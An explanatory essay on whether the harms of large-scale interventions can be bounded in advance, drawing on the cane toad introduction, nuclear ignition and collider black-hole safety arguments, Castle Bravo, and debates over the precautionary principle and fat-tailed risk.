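# Bounding the unforeseen consequences of large-scale interventions

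## What it means to bound an unforeseen consequence

A large-scale intervention is a deliberate change to a system such as a river basin, a species or the climate. It usually has side effects, some of which nobody predicted. Bounding an unforeseen consequence means giving, before acting, a justified upper limit on the harm it could do, even though nobody can yet say what it will be. The release of cane toads in Queensland in 1935 is a well-documented case of an intervention that went ahead without such a limit.

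### The cane toad case

Queensland's cane growers had been losing crops since the 1880s to white grubs, native beetle larvae that eat the roots of the cane. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, a factsheet from the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions, describes about 25 years of work by government entomologists on insecticides, soil fumigation, parasitic fungi and changes in farming practice. The more promising methods cost too much or were hard to obtain, and the rest did not work.

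In 1932 a speaker at a sugar congress in Puerto Rico presented a paper on using a large American toad, *Bufo marinus*, as a biological control (a living enemy released against a pest). A Hawaiian entomologist took some of the toads home. Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad* reports that Reginald Mungomery, of Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, went to Honolulu in June 1935, where he and two colleagues caught 102 toads in one night, 51 of each sex. All but one survived the voyage. They bred in a purpose-built pen, and on 19 August, eight weeks after the survivors arrived, Mungomery and an assistant released 2,400 toads around Gordonvale, near Cairns.

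The scheme did not look reckless at the time. Its backers included the national science body, the Queensland government and the prime minister, according to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*. Officials had also made some inquiries. Newspaper reports collected in Miller's *TOAD ARMY LANDS* (2012) show that they noted the toad's tolerance of a wide range of climates and reasoned that, because it feeds at night, it would spare the useful insects that fly by day. But these inquiries concerned how the toad behaved elsewhere. PestSmart cites a historian who found no evidence that the Bureau tested whether the toads would eat Queensland's beetles, and nobody assessed what harm they might do.

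As the toads arrived, a Rockhampton newspaper pointed out a flaw in the plan. The Puerto Rican beetle returned to the soil every morning, where toads could reach it, but Queensland's grey-back beetle spent about 14 days in the trees between first emerging and coming down to lay its eggs. A more serious problem was that, according to The Conversation, nobody understood what the toad's poison would do to native animals that tried to eat a toad.

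Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, objected publicly soon after the first release, writing that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". The federal health department banned further releases late in 1935. Growers and the Queensland government lobbied against the ban, the prime minister lifted it, and releases resumed in September 1936.

*A famous failure* (Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, 2020) finds that sugar production did not rise significantly after the toads were introduced, and suggests why. The toads ate ants that preyed on the beetles, poisoned monitor lizards that also ate them, and may have helped crop-eating rodents, which can eat toads unharmed. If that is right, the toads helped the pest they were brought in to control, in ways nobody had considered.

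The toads' effect on wildlife was uneven. In *Chronic effects of an invasive species on an animal community*, Doody, Rhind and colleagues followed three species of predatory lizard at two sites in tropical Australia, where the lizards' numbers had fallen by 71 to 97 per cent when the toads came. Twelve years after the invasion, none had recovered, and 630 km of river surveys found no trace of two of the three. A smaller lizard, freed from its predators, had increased by about 500 per cent. Shine's 2010 review, *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) in Australia*, concluded that the toads had driven no native species extinct and that some badly hit species recover within a few decades. These findings are compatible because a lizard can vanish from a river and survive elsewhere.

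Published figures for the toads' range run from over 1.2 million square kilometres in *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader* to "several million" in *Population Genetics Meets Ecology*. The toads are still spreading. Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026) reports a forecast that they will invade the Pilbara, in Western Australia, by 2041 if nobody stops them. It describes removing them afterwards as "virtually impossible".

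### Unforeseen effects and where they come from

Every unforeseen effect is unintended, because nobody can intend an effect they have not predicted, but an unintended effect may be foreseen. A doctor who prescribes a drug foresees its side effects and does not want them, but accepts them for the sake of the cure. After a harm occurs, the proper question is why the people in charge went ahead if they foresaw it, and what they could have known if they did not. People often use "unintended" and "unforeseen" interchangeably, and officials have a motive to blur the distinction, since ignorance is easier to forgive than a bad decision made knowingly.

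Whether an effect counts as unforeseen also depends on who was acting and when. At the release in August 1935, officials did not foresee that the toad would become a pest. They had considered the possibility and found no reason to expect it. By September 1936 they had Froggatt's warning but rejected it, which is a different failure from never having heard it. The warning also covered only part of what followed. Froggatt worried about an animal with no enemies and a broad appetite, but the widely quoted sentence from his warning does not mention poison.

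In a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the American sociologist Robert K. Merton named five sources of unforeseen effects. The toads illustrate three of them, and Merton's own examples illustrate the other two.

- Ignorance. Nobody in Queensland understood how the toad's poison would act on native predators.
- Error. The Bureau assumed that a method reported to work on Puerto Rico's beetles would work on beetles with different habits.
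- The "imperious immediacy of interest", Merton's phrase for wanting a result so badly that one does not look past it. Growers with dying cane lobbied to end the ban, though nobody had yet studied the toads' effects.
- Basic values, which lead people to do a thing because it is right, whatever follows. The Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift produced wealth, and the wealth wore away the thrift.
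- Self-defeating prediction, in which a forecast changes what people do. Marx's forecast of deepening misery among workers helped to spur the labour movement that relieved it.

Better science helps with ignorance and error, but much less with the growers, who could have waited for a study and did not want to. Self-defeating prediction is a particular problem for anyone who publishes a bound, because people who hear that an action is safe may do more of it, or do it less carefully, than the calculation assumed.

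### Three grades of ignorance

Ignorance comes in degrees. In the mildest case, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as with a fair die or the car accidents a large insurer covers. They can calculate how often each outcome will occur, though not which will come next.

The situation is worse when people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. In 1935, anyone could have said that the toads might or might not eat enough grey-back beetles to save the crop, but there were no trials from which to estimate the probability of either outcome.

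The deepest level of uncertainty is unawareness, which means not knowing what the possible outcomes are. Nobody seems to have considered that the toads might kill monitor lizards and that more beetles would survive as a result, so nobody could assign that outcome a probability. Standard decision theory assumes a complete list of outcomes, and philosophers disagree about what a rational person should do without such a list.

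The usual way to bound effects that nobody has thought of is to cap some total that all effects depend on, instead of listing them. Suppose Mungomery had released 2,400 toads that could not breed. There would never have been more than 2,400 of them, they could have occupied only the ground that 2,400 toads can reach, and the poisoning would have ended with the last toad. These limits would have held even if the toads poisoned animals in ways nobody had imagined. But if the toads had carried a parasite that could breed in native frogs, capping the number of toads would not have capped the parasite. A bound of this kind is only as reliable as the claim that every harm depends on the quantity it limits.

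### Four things a bound can limit

A bound may limit the size of a harm, its probability, its spread or its duration. People easily confuse these, and the plan to keep cane toads out of the Pilbara shows why they should be kept separate. finanzen.at's *Rio Tinto backs $20 million effort to stop Pilbara cane toads* (2026) describes a project, due to start in 2027, in which workers will modify or seal off 685 water sources, including tanks and troughs, across 7,500 square kilometres south of Broome. Toads need water every few days in the dry season, so a wide enough dry strip should stop their spread.

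If the strip works, it limits how far the harm spreads, but not how severe it is or how long it lasts. A monitor population to the north can still fall by 97 per cent, and the lizards that Doody and colleagues surveyed had not begun to recover after twelve years. A line on a map also doesn't give the probability that the line will hold. Estimating that would require knowing how often a trough leaks, how far toads travel in an exceptionally wet year, and how likely somebody is to carry one south in a truck.

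### The safe region

A person deciding what to do needs these ideas in a form that applies to actions. One common form is a safe region, the set of all actions whose chance of causing a stated harm within a stated time is low enough. In symbols:

S = { a : P(harm by time T | do(a)) ≤ ε }

Here *a* is an action, described in enough detail to carry out, including which toads, how many, where and when. *Harm* is an event defined in advance, precisely enough that observers could later agree whether it happened. *T* is the date by which it must happen to count. P is a probability, and the upright bar means "given that". ε (epsilon) is the largest probability of harm that the decision-makers will accept, perhaps 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. An action belongs to the region S if its probability of harm is at most ε.

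Harm, T and ε are all choices, and each changes the answer. If harm means the extinction of a native species, the Queensland release had caused none by the time of Shine's review, 75 years on. If it means that some population of monitor lizards falls by half, the release caused severe harm. We can't infer the probability beforehand from one outcome, but this one shows how much the two definitions differ. The choice of T matters as much. Toads reached Kakadu National Park, in the Northern Territory, in 2001, so a planner in 1935 who looked fifty years ahead would have left out their arrival there. The Conversation dates the first survey of their effect on Australian fauna to 1975, so a forty-year trial could have ended before anyone had measured the harm.

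A value of ε that seems strict for one action can be lax for many. If 100 independent projects each carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If each carries a one-in-a-million chance, the combined chance is about 1 in 10,000. People do repeat some interventions this often. For example, they have helped toads colonise some 138 territories.

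Choosing a later T, a broader definition of harm or a smaller ε can only remove actions from the region, and the region may end up empty. Some harms may happen whatever anyone does, as when drought kills the lizards, so even doing nothing can fail the test. A fair assessment therefore compares the probability of harm under the action with its probability under inaction.

### Doing and observing

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(a) means that somebody carries out *a*, rather than merely finding that *a* has occurred. Ordinary statistics can miss this distinction.

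Suppose half of 100 cane farms have grubs. Crops are poor on 60 per cent of the infested farms and 10 per cent of the clean ones, and toads don't change either figure. Growers release toads on the infested farms only. A visitor who compares farms will therefore find poor crops on 60 per cent of those with toads and 10 per cent of those without, and may conclude that toads ruin cane. But if the visitor released toads on farms picked at random, an average of 35 per cent of those farms would have poor crops, the same as with no toads at all. The first comparison is misleading because the growers put toads only where there were already grubs.

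The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, because the entomologist who helped with the 1935 release recalled that in 1936 the young toads went to grub-affected farms. The error can also make a harmful action look safe if people have tried it only where conditions were good. A model fitted to records of past choices will have the same error unless its makers correct for why people chose as they did.

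### World models, priors and posteriors

The probabilities in the definition come from a world model, a description used to predict what follows from an action. A world model can be as crude as the Bureau's reasoning in 1935 that toads eat beetles, so more toads would mean fewer grubs and more sugar. It can also be a set of equations that a scientist writes by hand, or a learned model, which a machine-learning method has fitted to data.

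There is usually more than one candidate theory, and people think some are more likely than others. A theory's prior is the probability someone gives it before looking at the data, and its posterior is the probability after taking the data into account. Suppose an official in 1935 is 80 per cent sure that toads will control the beetles. Ten years later, sugar production has not risen. The official thinks this result had a 20 per cent chance if the toads work and a 90 per cent chance if they do not. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for "they work" and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "they do not". The posterior for "they work" is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.18), or about 47 per cent, down from a prior of 80 per cent.

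One can judge an action by averaging the models' predictions, weighting each prediction by its model's posterior probability. If a model with a posterior of 90 per cent gives the action a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, and a rival with the remaining 10 per cent gives it a 20 per cent chance, the average is about 2.1 per cent, almost all of it from the less probable model.

The arithmetic's most important limitation here is that it leaves out theories nobody has thought of. Updating multiplies a theory's prior by some factor, and these theories have no prior. The posteriors of the listed theories will still add up to 100 per cent, even if all of them are false.

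People who accept these definitions still disagree about how much anyone can bound in advance. Some argue that conservation laws and past events such as volcanic eruptions already provide bounds on what an intervention can do. Sceptics hold that no calculation over known possibilities covers the unknown ones, so some consequences cannot be justifiably bounded. Others would change a system in small steps and stay near conditions that people have already lived through, hoping to catch mistakes while they are still reversible. Another group expects that a learned model can map the safe region well enough to act on, given enough data and a reliable warning for conditions outside that data. The most cautious would permit an action only if it falls inside the safe region under every plausible world model, including the unlikely ones.

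## The case that physical law and natural precedent set limits

Physicists have ruled out some catastrophes without predicting everything an action would do. Sometimes a conservation law is enough. For example, a chain reaction that loses energy faster than it gains it will die out, however it began. In other cases, the same kind of event has happened many times in nature, more violently than people could arrange, without the feared result. Neither argument needs a complete list of outcomes, which makes both attractive for bounding effects that nobody has thought of. The best-developed examples concern whether a burning atmosphere or a black hole could end the world.

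### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

*Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the first fear to the physicist Edward Teller, who raised it at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, California. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would collide and react, releasing energy that might heat the next layer of air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk.

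Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first bombs. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. The air would gain energy from reactions between nitrogen nuclei and lose it mostly as radiation, which fast electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. Because air is transparent, this radiation escapes instead of keeping the air hot.

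Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three men deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they came into contact, that each reaction would release about as much energy as the most dangerous of the likely reactions, and that all the energy would stay where it was produced.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the safety factor, shrinks as the air gets hotter and falls to about 1.6 at just over 10 million electronvolts, or roughly 100 billion degrees. The report calls this narrowing disquieting, but gives two reasons why the real margin is wider. A bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which would take a far larger bomb than any then under consideration. And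 in a fireball that large, the escaping light would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

The factor of 1.6 comes from stacking pessimistic assumptions, so the true ratio should be higher. This makes it more reassuring than a best estimate of 1.6, which would leave a thin margin. The three still left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and asked for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause worldwide contamination, which the energy balance did not limit.

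In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, worked out what it would take to ignite the Earth's air or oceans. They concluded that no explosion could do it. An ocean with 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real one might ignite, but only if set off by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Cosmic rays and the collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together. If space has extra dimensions, as some theories propose, these collisions might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these black holes to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. But when CERN assessed the danger, no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly. A black hole that did not evaporate might settle inside the Earth and grow.

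CERN's safety group argued from precedent. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth since it formed, some with far more energy than the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) can supply. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the energy needed to match an LHC collision, which is equivalent to running the collider's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times. Cosmic rays hitting all the stars in the visible universe have done the equivalent about 10³¹ times.

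The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of collision produce black holes at different speeds. The LHC's two beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated that this difference matters little for electrically charged black holes, because the matter they pass through would slow them down. The Earth would stop those of up to about half the greatest mass the LHC could make, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. But a neutral black hole interacts only through gravity, so a fast one might hit about one particle on its way through the Earth and then leave. Even if billions of these had passed through harmlessly,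 a slow one could still be dangerous.

So Giddings and Mangano looked for objects dense enough to stop fast neutral black holes. A white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is denser still. Any stable black holes made by cosmic rays would lodge in these stars and consume them, but astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

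How fast a black hole would grow depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions affect gravity. Below this distance, called the crossover radius, gravity would be stronger than the ordinary law predicts, and a black hole would grow faster. Nobody knows the crossover radius, so the two physicists considered every possible value. If it is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed the old white dwarfs. These ranges overlap, so no value would let black holes threaten the Earth without also having destroyed those stars. The overlap is a conservative estimate, because the physicists assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

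The argument requires white dwarfs that are heavy enough to stop the black holes and have weak magnetic fields, because a strong field drains energy from cosmic rays before they land. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider dispute, notes that the argument ultimately depended on eight particular white dwarfs. Neutron stars have much stronger fields, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars with a companion star close by. Cosmic rays would strike the companion, and a neutral black hole created there could fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetism. They treated this as supporting evidence because its strength depends on the mix of protons and heavier nuclei in the cosmic rays.

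A limit of this kind has to be worked out again for a more powerful machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, did so for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They checked which kinds of black hole could threaten the Earth and what those black holes would do to dense stars.

### What survivors can infer

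Arguments from survival have another problem, which philosophers call observation selection. People can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed, so even if disasters wiped out most planets every few thousand years, the remaining observers would still look back on an unbroken history. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) concluded in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security.

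Their remedy was to use evidence from places where a catastrophe would have left observers alive to see it. If Mars had collapsed into a black hole, its gravity would still pull on the other planets, and astronomers would notice. White dwarfs are useful evidence for the same reason, since the destruction of a distant star would not have stopped anyone on Earth from recording it.

This remedy fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could observe that it had happened elsewhere, because no signal could arrive before the destruction did. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed. They assumed that vacuum decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, after an average wait of τ (tau) years. The chance that a region lasts for a time *t* is then e^(−t/τ). If τ were 1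 billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years as to last 9.1 billion, the age of the universe when the Earth formed. Most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed as late as it did, Tegmark and Bostrom could conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

Tegmark and Bostrom rounded this to a risk of at most 1 in a billion per year. An earlier safety report on a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, had suggested that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. They therefore divided their figure by 1,000 and put the annual risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion.

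The physicist Adrian Kent found an error in this argument in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists, so a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, and the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the danger. This objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planet formed there, and vacuum decay was the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. Kent's second objection is harder to answer. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven analysis supports dividing by only 10, which would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion, and nobody had shown that those assumptions were improbable enough to ignore. Kent also disputed that even a 1 in a trillion risk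 is reassuring when the loss would include every future generation.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Kent's reply illustrates a general weakness of very small numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

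P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first product covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second the case where it is flawed. Suppose a report claims a risk of 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The second product is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. That is 100 times the claimed risk, so a better calculation that lowered the report's figure to 1 in a trillion would barely change the reader's estimate.

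Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. They also examined a published limit on the danger from strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. The limit was 2 in a billion per year of operating the Brookhaven collider, and it took about 30 steps to derive. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times that limit.

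An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet's interior. Ord and colleagues use a hydrogen bomb as their example of a failed model in a field where scientists understood the theory well and knew the stakes.

### The Castle Bravo test

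In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a new type of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands. The bomb released 15 megatons. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers had predicted 6, with a range of 4 to 8.

The error came from the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to react and the more plentiful lithium-7 to do almost nothing, but fast neutrons from the explosion broke lithium-7 into helium and tritium, an extremely powerful fusion fuel. The same mistake affected Romeo, another bomb in the series, which was originally predicted to yield 4 megatons. After Bravo the designers revised the predicted range to between 1.5 and 15 megatons, and Romeo produced 11.

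Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the area of Bravo's fallout at 7,000 square miles (about 18,000 square kilometres). The fallout reached inhabited islands, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom later died. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), counts about 665 islanders who received excessive doses.

Kunkle and Ristvet complicate the usual account of Bravo as a plain case of a broken limit. The best estimate of the yield was badly wrong, but an upper limit set to allow for error held. Before the test, the scientists in charge of safety had asked the designers for the largest possible yield, as distinct from the most likely one. A message of 18 February 1954 gave an upper limit that allowed for 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, assumed a still larger explosion when deciding how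 far away aircraft should stay, which may have saved lives. The Archive treats 8 megatons as the estimated maximum, but the dated message is better evidence of the figure the safety planners had.

The limit on the energy released was correct, but it did not protect the islanders because it did not limit where the fallout would land. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached Rongelap and Rongerik atolls even if the bomb had performed as designed. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud similar in height and width to Bravo's. Bravo also exploded on a reef, throwing up coarse debris that quickly fell back to the surface.

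### Replies to the flawed-argument problem

One objection to Ord and colleagues is that an error could just as well mean that the true risk is smaller than estimated. That holds for a middling estimate, but a claimed risk of 1 in a billion is already so close to zero that almost any large error would have to be an underestimate. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The collider is different because physicists had described specific ways it might cause a disaster.

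A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The Brookhaven collider ran for five years on a safety case that had overlooked observation selection, and correcting the omission revealed no danger. The formula allows for this through P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, but this is the term people know least about. In an example for the LHC, Ord and colleagues accepted a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed. To stay within that limit, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and nobody had given a reason to think it was.

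The most promising way to reduce the risk of relying on a flawed argument is to have several independent ones. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues credit Giddings and Mangano with this kind of reasoning. Several theories predict that small black holes evaporate. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would rule out any danger. If that argument fails too, the survival of dense stars provides another. But arguments can share a hidden mistake, as the forecasts for Bravo and Romeo did, and comparing those two forecasts before the tests would have made both look more trustworthy.

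Outside reviewers are more likely to find mistakes that a group shares, and Ord and colleagues suggest pairing a team that assesses the risk with a second team that tries to show the danger is real. CERN's review fell some way short of this. Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote both the central 2008 paper and the safety report that relied on it. *The Black Hole Case* records that CERN's group received the paper before other scientists could see it, and that a CERN committee then described the group's work as "proof" of safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) bases its case for outside review partly on repeated changes in the official reasons for believing the experiments safe. Physicists' assurances from 1999 proved substantially mistaken, a 2003 report relied on black holes evaporating, and the 2008 paper added an argument based on stars. When the physicist Rainer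 Plaga criticised that paper, Mangano and his co-author answered some of his objections and left others unanswered.

This suggests that expert safety arguments about colliders have needed repair more often than 1 time in 1,000. It does not expose an error in the white-dwarf argument, which does not depend on the earlier ones and which critics can check step by step. The case for the LHC's safety is strong, but much of its strength comes from the number of separate things that would have to be wrong, and little comes from a very small probability that any one of them is wrong.

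### Where such limits apply

These arguments work best when the harm depends on a measurable quantity governed by a conservation law. A reservoir cannot release more water than it holds, so its volume limits the flood, whatever makes the dam fail. But this limits only the water, and the number of deaths also depends on who lives downstream. Arguments from precedent also require that nature has done the same thing many times and at least as intensely, that observers could have seen the failures, and that people can calculate the effect of any remaining difference, as collider physicists could for the speed of a black hole.

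Queensland's officials also had a precedent in the toads of Puerto Rico and Hawaii, but they could not calculate how new prey and new predators would change the outcome. Conservation of energy limited how many toads Queensland's insects could feed, but that limit was far too high to prevent the invasion. The harm also depended on which species the toads ate, poisoned or displaced, which no conservation law determines.

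Other interventions fall between the toad and the collider. Volcanic eruptions are a partial precedent for spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, have no known precedent. Tegmark and Bostrom said their limit does not cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, and they gave engineered microorganisms as an example.

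The effects of intervening in a society are even harder to bound in this way. Societies have no obvious conserved quantity that would cap the harm a policy can do. Any given policy has been tried only a few times, each among people with different laws, beliefs and technology. Ord and colleagues observe that most risk assessments concern systems scientists understand less well than the path of an asteroid, and that scientists often have only models they already know to be incomplete or wrong.

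## The case that some consequences cannot be bounded

Besides pointing to incomplete models, sceptics about bounds argue that for some interventions nobody could justify an upper limit on the harm, however good the science. One argument is that even a small probability of harm may be unacceptable if the harm would spread through a whole system and nobody could undo it. Another is that an action's effects may continue indefinitely, and nobody can tell whether those in the distant future will be good or bad overall. The first argument would rule out certain interventions, whereas the second gives no more reason to hold back than to go ahead.

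### The argument from ruin

Many laws and treaties contain a precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious threat before scientists are certain of it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a version that is stricter but applies to fewer cases. Under it, anyone who wants to do something that might cause ruin must first show, to near-certainty, that it is safe. Ruin, a term from the mathematics of gambling and insurance, means a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler has no money left to bet or a species goes extinct.

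Small chances of ruin accumulate when the risk is repeated. If an action carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving it 1,000 times is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving it 5,000 times is less than 1 per cent. Each decision can look reasonable by itself, because whoever survived the last one has the same reasons to take the risk again. People cannot rebuild after ruin and learn from what went wrong, as they can after other disasters.

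Taleb and colleagues conclude that weighing harms against benefits makes no sense when ruin is possible. They measure harm by how much an event destroys and for how long, so a permanent loss counts as infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. We can't learn from experience either, because there is no clear evidence of ruin until it happens. In effect, they define the safe region by setting ε, the largest acceptable probability of harm, to zero whenever the harm is ruin.

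They apply this rule only where harm can spread. An accident at a nuclear power station can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local and well studied, so they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power on a small scale. They also exempt vaccination. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because the crops can crossbreed with wild plants and farmers grow a few varieties of them over huge areas. They don't think a run of harmless years would show that the crops are safe, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

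The claim that ruin is inevitable assumes that the risk stays roughly constant. If people learn, so that each repetition is half as risky as the last, the risks could be 1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 and so on, which add up to only 1/500. The chance of surviving every repetition would then be about 99.8 per cent.

Assigning ruin an infinite cost causes more trouble. If every option carries some chance of ruin, every option has an infinite expected cost, and the calculation gives the same result for a 1 in 10 chance as for a 1 in a billion chance. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating everyday risks as practically zero, arguing that life has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. But observation selection undermines this inference, as it does other arguments from the Earth's survival. The record is better evidence about smaller catastrophes, such as the collapse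 of life on one island.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who holds back a new drug until it is proved safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. If a possible serious harm is enough to rule out an action, the regulator can neither approve the drug nor withhold it. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks, especially new and artificial ones, and overlook others.

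Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from ruin. A person who crosses the road carelessly may die, but the harm does not spread to everyone else, so their rule does not forbid crossing roads. This answers Sunstein when only one option threatens ruin, but sometimes inaction threatens it too. Suppose unchecked warming had a 2 per cent chance of causing ruin, and spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cut this to 1 per cent while adding a 0.5 per cent risk of its own. Spraying would reduce the total risk to about 1.5 per cent, yet a ban on any action that might cause ruin would forbid it.

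Taleb and colleagues oppose adding one intervention to counter the dangers of another, because the remedy may also have unforeseen effects. They would rather remove the cause, which here would mean cutting emissions. That is good advice when there is time to follow it, but otherwise they can't use their principle to choose between two risks of ruin unless they stop treating ruin as infinitely bad and prefer the smaller probability.

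Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers a way to keep the principle without paralysis. Steel argues that any version of the principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportionate, which involves two tests. The version used to justify a precaution must not also count against it (consistency), and people should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test (efficiency).

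A rule might forbid an action if scientists can describe a plausible way for it to cause irreversible harm to wildlife. Such a rule would have stopped the release of cane toads once somebody had pointed out the danger of their poison. A ban on the toads would have passed the consistency test, because leaving Queensland's cane fields alone posed no comparable threat to wildlife. Under the efficiency test, a trial with sterile toads might then have been preferable to a complete ban.

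Steel's approach therefore answers Sunstein, but a rule that requires a plausible mechanism does not cover harms whose mechanism nobody has imagined. In early 1935, it would not have covered the toads' poison. If the rule required no mechanism, almost any action would trigger it, including most precautions.

### Fat tails

Ruin usually lies at the extreme end, or tail, of the range of possible outcomes. Whether people can bound its probability depends on how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get more extreme.

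The chances of extreme events fall very quickly in a thin-tailed distribution. On the bell curve, or normal distribution, the chance of a result more than 5 standard deviations above average is about 1 in 3.5 million, and for 10 standard deviations it is about 1 in 10²³. The chances fall much more slowly in a fat-tailed distribution. If the chance of exceeding size *x* is proportional to 1/x², doubling *x* only cuts the chance to a quarter, however large *x* already is. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the difference with weight and wealth. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people put together.

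With thin tails, an analyst can ignore events beyond some size and still get nearly the right answer, but with fat tails, one event can outweigh all the others. A long quiet period is then weak evidence of safety. Economic data were so stable from the 1980s that economists called the period the "great moderation", but the crash of 2008 followed. Taleb and colleagues attribute fat tails largely to connection. The effects of accidents average out when the accidents stay separate, but links between banks, or ships that carry pests between continents, let one failure set off others.

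### The dismal theorem

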